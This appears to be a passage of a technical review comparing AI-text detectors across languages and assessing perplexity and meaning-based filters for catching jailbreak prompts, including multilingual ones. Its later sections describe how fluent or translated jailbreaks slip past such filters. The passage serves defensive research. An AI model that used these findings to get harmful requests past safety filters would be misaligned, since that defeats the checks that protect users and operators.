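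Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT both rely on a language model's probabilities. Binoculars divides a text's average surprisal by the average surprisal expected if a second model had chosen the tokens. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the text's tokens are more probable than the alternatives the model might have chosen. The table gives the share of machine-written articles that each detector misclassified as human-written.

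| Language | Luminol-AIDetect | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Portuguese | 1.0% | 43.7% | 36.7% |
| Chinese | 12.9% | 50.8% | 68.1% |
| Dutch | 10.0% | 93.3% | 55.0% |
| Russian | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Greek | 0% | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| Czech | 11.3% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Slovenian | 51.3% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Average of all 18 | 8.7% | 82.3% | 58.0% |

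Nearly all the rival detectors' mistakes were machine-written articles labelled as human. On average, Binoculars mislabelled only 0.2% of human articles and Fast-DetectGPT 0.9%, but outside English they often labelled both human and machine-written articles as human. A naturalness filter with a threshold far too high for a language would fail similarly, with hardly any false alarms or detections.

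La Cava and Tagarelli attribute the rivals' failure to tokenization. Text in these languages breaks into more pieces, they argue, and small changes then make the probabilities less stable. They did not test this explanation, and several of their own results fit it poorly:

- Fast-DetectGPT missed fewer articles in Russian than in Dutch or Czech, although its scoring model, GPT-Neo, uses GPT-2's tokenizer, which splits Russian into far more tokens than English.
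- Binoculars did much better in Chinese than in Dutch, Czech or Slovenian, which all use Latin letters.
- Luminol-AIDetect uses the same scoring model as Fast-DetectGPT, yet reports no misses in Russian or Greek.
- Both averages in the Binoculars score cover the same tokens, so the number of tokens cancels out.

Fragmentation may still contribute, but so may the scoring models' limited training in these languages, or thresholds that suit only English. One could isolate the effect of fragmentation by splitting the same articles into smaller tokens and checking whether the misses increase.

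### Comparing a text with its shuffled version

Luminol-AIDetect shuffles the sentences of a text, or the words if there is only one sentence, and measures perplexity before and after. In English, shuffling typically made the perplexity of machine-written text four to five times as high, while that of human text usually rose by only 20% to 60%. The idea is that people vary more in how they move from one sentence to the next, so changing the order raises the perplexity of human text less. La Cava and Tagarelli learned the typical values from English news and applied them to all 18 languages.

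Each text serves as its own baseline, so the method needs no translation and no unit such as the byte that has to mean the same in every language. Shuffling hardly changes the number of tokens N. If S is the total surprisal of the original and S′ that of the shuffled version, then

$$\ln\frac{\mathrm{PPL}'}{\mathrm{PPL}}=\frac{S'-S}{N}$$

Any surprisal that the two versions share cancels out, but the remainder is still an average per token, so the tokenizer can affect the result. In this invented example, shuffling raises total surprisal by 20% in both languages.

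| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 | 400 |
| Total surprisal, original (nats) | 300 | 600 |
| Total surprisal, shuffled (nats) | 360 | 720 |
| Perplexity, original | 20.1 | 4.5 |
| Perplexity, shuffled | 36.6 | 6.0 |
| Difference in perplexity | 16.5 | 1.6 |
| Ratio of perplexities | 1.82 | 1.35 |
| Ratio of total surprisals | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Only the last row is the same in both languages, because the token count cancels out there. Luminol-AIDetect instead combines several measures, including the sum, difference and ratio of the two perplexities, all of which depend on the token count. The method's design is therefore not enough to support La Cava and Tagarelli's claim that shuffling works largely the same way in every language.

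Their error rates come from two groups of settings, one chosen to minimize false positives and the other to minimize misses. The near-zero false positive rate and the average miss rate of 8.7% therefore don't describe a single detector. The absence of misses in Russian and Greek is hard to interpret without the false positive rate at the same settings, since a detector that called everything machine-written would also miss nothing. Replacing GPT-Neo with GPT-2 as the scoring model raised the average false positive rate across the 18 languages from almost zero to 6.1%.

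A naturalness filter could use the same idea. Shuffling gibberish should barely change its total surprisal, because it has no sensible order to lose, while shuffling an ordinary sentence should make it much less probable. This would work only in languages the scoring model predicts fairly well. If the model has learned almost no Shan, shuffling an ordinary Shan sentence might change its score as little as shuffling gibberish. La Cava and Tagarelli did not try the method on prompts, and they list very short texts as an unsolved problem for all current detectors.

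### Benchmarks that set new thresholds

If the rival detectors failed partly because their thresholds suited only English, they should do better with thresholds set on text in the language being tested. *IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds this way for Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. It also reports AUROC, the probability that a random machine-written text gets a more machine-like score than a random human-written one. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, and guessing gives 50%.

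| Detector | Hindi | Telugu | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal alone | 75.6% | 84.9% | 80.4% |
| Binoculars | 76.0% | 86.2% | 89.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 61.8% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| LRR (probabilities and ranks of tokens) | 77.7% | 55.1% | 47.1% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on labelled examples | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Most of the probability-based detectors still give a useful signal in all three languages, though usually a weaker one in Hindi. Binoculars, which missed nearly everything in many of the 18 languages, does quite well in Telugu and Tamil. The two studies used different languages and text generators, but the contrast suggests badly placed thresholds explain part of the earlier failure.

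The AUROC reported for LRR in Tamil is doubtful. Devalla and colleagues also report an F1 score of 86% for LRR in Tamil, averaged over human and machine text. A threshold that classifies about 86% of texts correctly implies an AUROC of at least 72%, so the reported AUROC and F1 score cannot both be right for the same test.

*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 detectors in eight languages. When the detectors could learn from all eight, language made little difference. Four representative detectors averaged an F1 of 80.5% in English and 81.9% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. When the thresholds came from other languages, the probability-based detectors lost about 17% on Arabic, Russian and Chinese, while a trained classifier, mDeBERTa, stayed above 95%.

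Strict limits on false positives caused larger problems. At a target false positive rate of 1%, Binoculars fell from an F1 of 75.9% to 59.8%, and average surprisal alone fell from 66.9% to 38.1%. Labelling everything as human would score 33.3% with equal numbers of human and machine texts, so average surprisal alone was almost useless at a rate that a prompt filter might need. Gibberish should be easier to detect than fluent machine writing, so a naturalness filter could do much better at the same rate.

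Text length also affected scores differently across languages. On the shortest texts, of about 64 tokens, the probability-based detectors scored 45% to 55% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese and 55% to 65% in the other languages. On longer texts, the gap narrowed and scores rose to between 65% and 73%. Many prompts are shorter than 64 tokens, but every text in Devalla and colleagues' benchmark has at least 400, so detectors may perform worse on prompts than they did in that benchmark.

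### Fluent requests and detectors that compare meaning

Filters that flag unnatural text are not built to catch fluently written harmful requests. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent attacks at any of five thresholds, and 346 of those attacks succeeded.

How well perplexity filters work matters especially in languages with little training data. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* that safety training concentrates on dominant languages, so models may refuse harmful requests less reliably in others. A stricter perplexity threshold for Burmese would not solve this, because it would flag harmless Burmese requests about as often as harmful ones.

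Some newer detectors compare meaning instead. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, collected 13,811 English jailbreak prompts and used a multilingual model to turn each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their filter converts each incoming prompt the same way and flags it if its vector is close enough to a stored one. They tested it on English prompts and on machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic.

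This study gives false positive rates by language for a prompt filter that uses similarity in meaning to stored English prompts rather than perplexity. On the first of four test sets, with a single threshold that appears to be 0.66, the filter flagged 80% of safe English prompts and 29% to 55% of safe translated ones, depending on the language and the translation software. Translations tend to be less similar to the stored prompts, so the same threshold is stricter for English. To bring false positives near 1%, the threshold had to be 0.79 for English and between 0.73 and 0.75 for the translations, so a filter that compares meaning still needs a separate threshold for each language.

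With those separate thresholds, the filter flagged 1.3% to 1.7% of safe prompts but only 23% to 27% of unsafe ones. Alanova and colleagues also report that filtering reduced successful jailbreaks on this test set by an average of 96%. That figure probably comes from a looser threshold that also flags many safe prompts, since a filter that catches only about a quarter of unsafe prompts is unlikely to achieve it.

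Results varied even more between test sets. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the filter caught 78.5% to 91.9% of attacks that mostly followed familiar templates, but only 3.3% to 6.4% of those in the most varied set. A fixed list of known attacks evidently does not represent harmful requests in general well.

Jiang and colleagues instead train a classifier, MLJailDe, on English prompts and their translations into ten languages, including Burmese, Tamil and Swahili. Training moves the vectors of jailbreak prompts closer together, whatever their language, and farther from those of ordinary prompts. Trained on English alone, the classifier caught only 10.6% of the attacks in the test set, or about 35 of 330. Since 30 of the 330 attacks were in English, it may have caught almost none in the other languages.

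The full version reached an F1 of 98.5% in the best of five training runs and averaged 97.3%. Its precision and detection rates imply one to ten false alarms per run among 330 ordinary prompts, a false positive rate of 0.3% to 3%. Asking GPT-5 whether each prompt was safe caught slightly more attacks, at 99.7%, but flagged about 9% of the ordinary prompts.

The figures for individual languages are much less certain, because the test set has only 30 ordinary prompts and 30 attacks in each. Even with no false alarms among 30 prompts, the true rate could be nearly 10%. Jiang and colleagues also tested the classifier on each of the ten languages after leaving that language out of training. It did worst in Burmese, where it caught 25 of the 30 attacks and flagged 2 of the 30 ordinary prompts.
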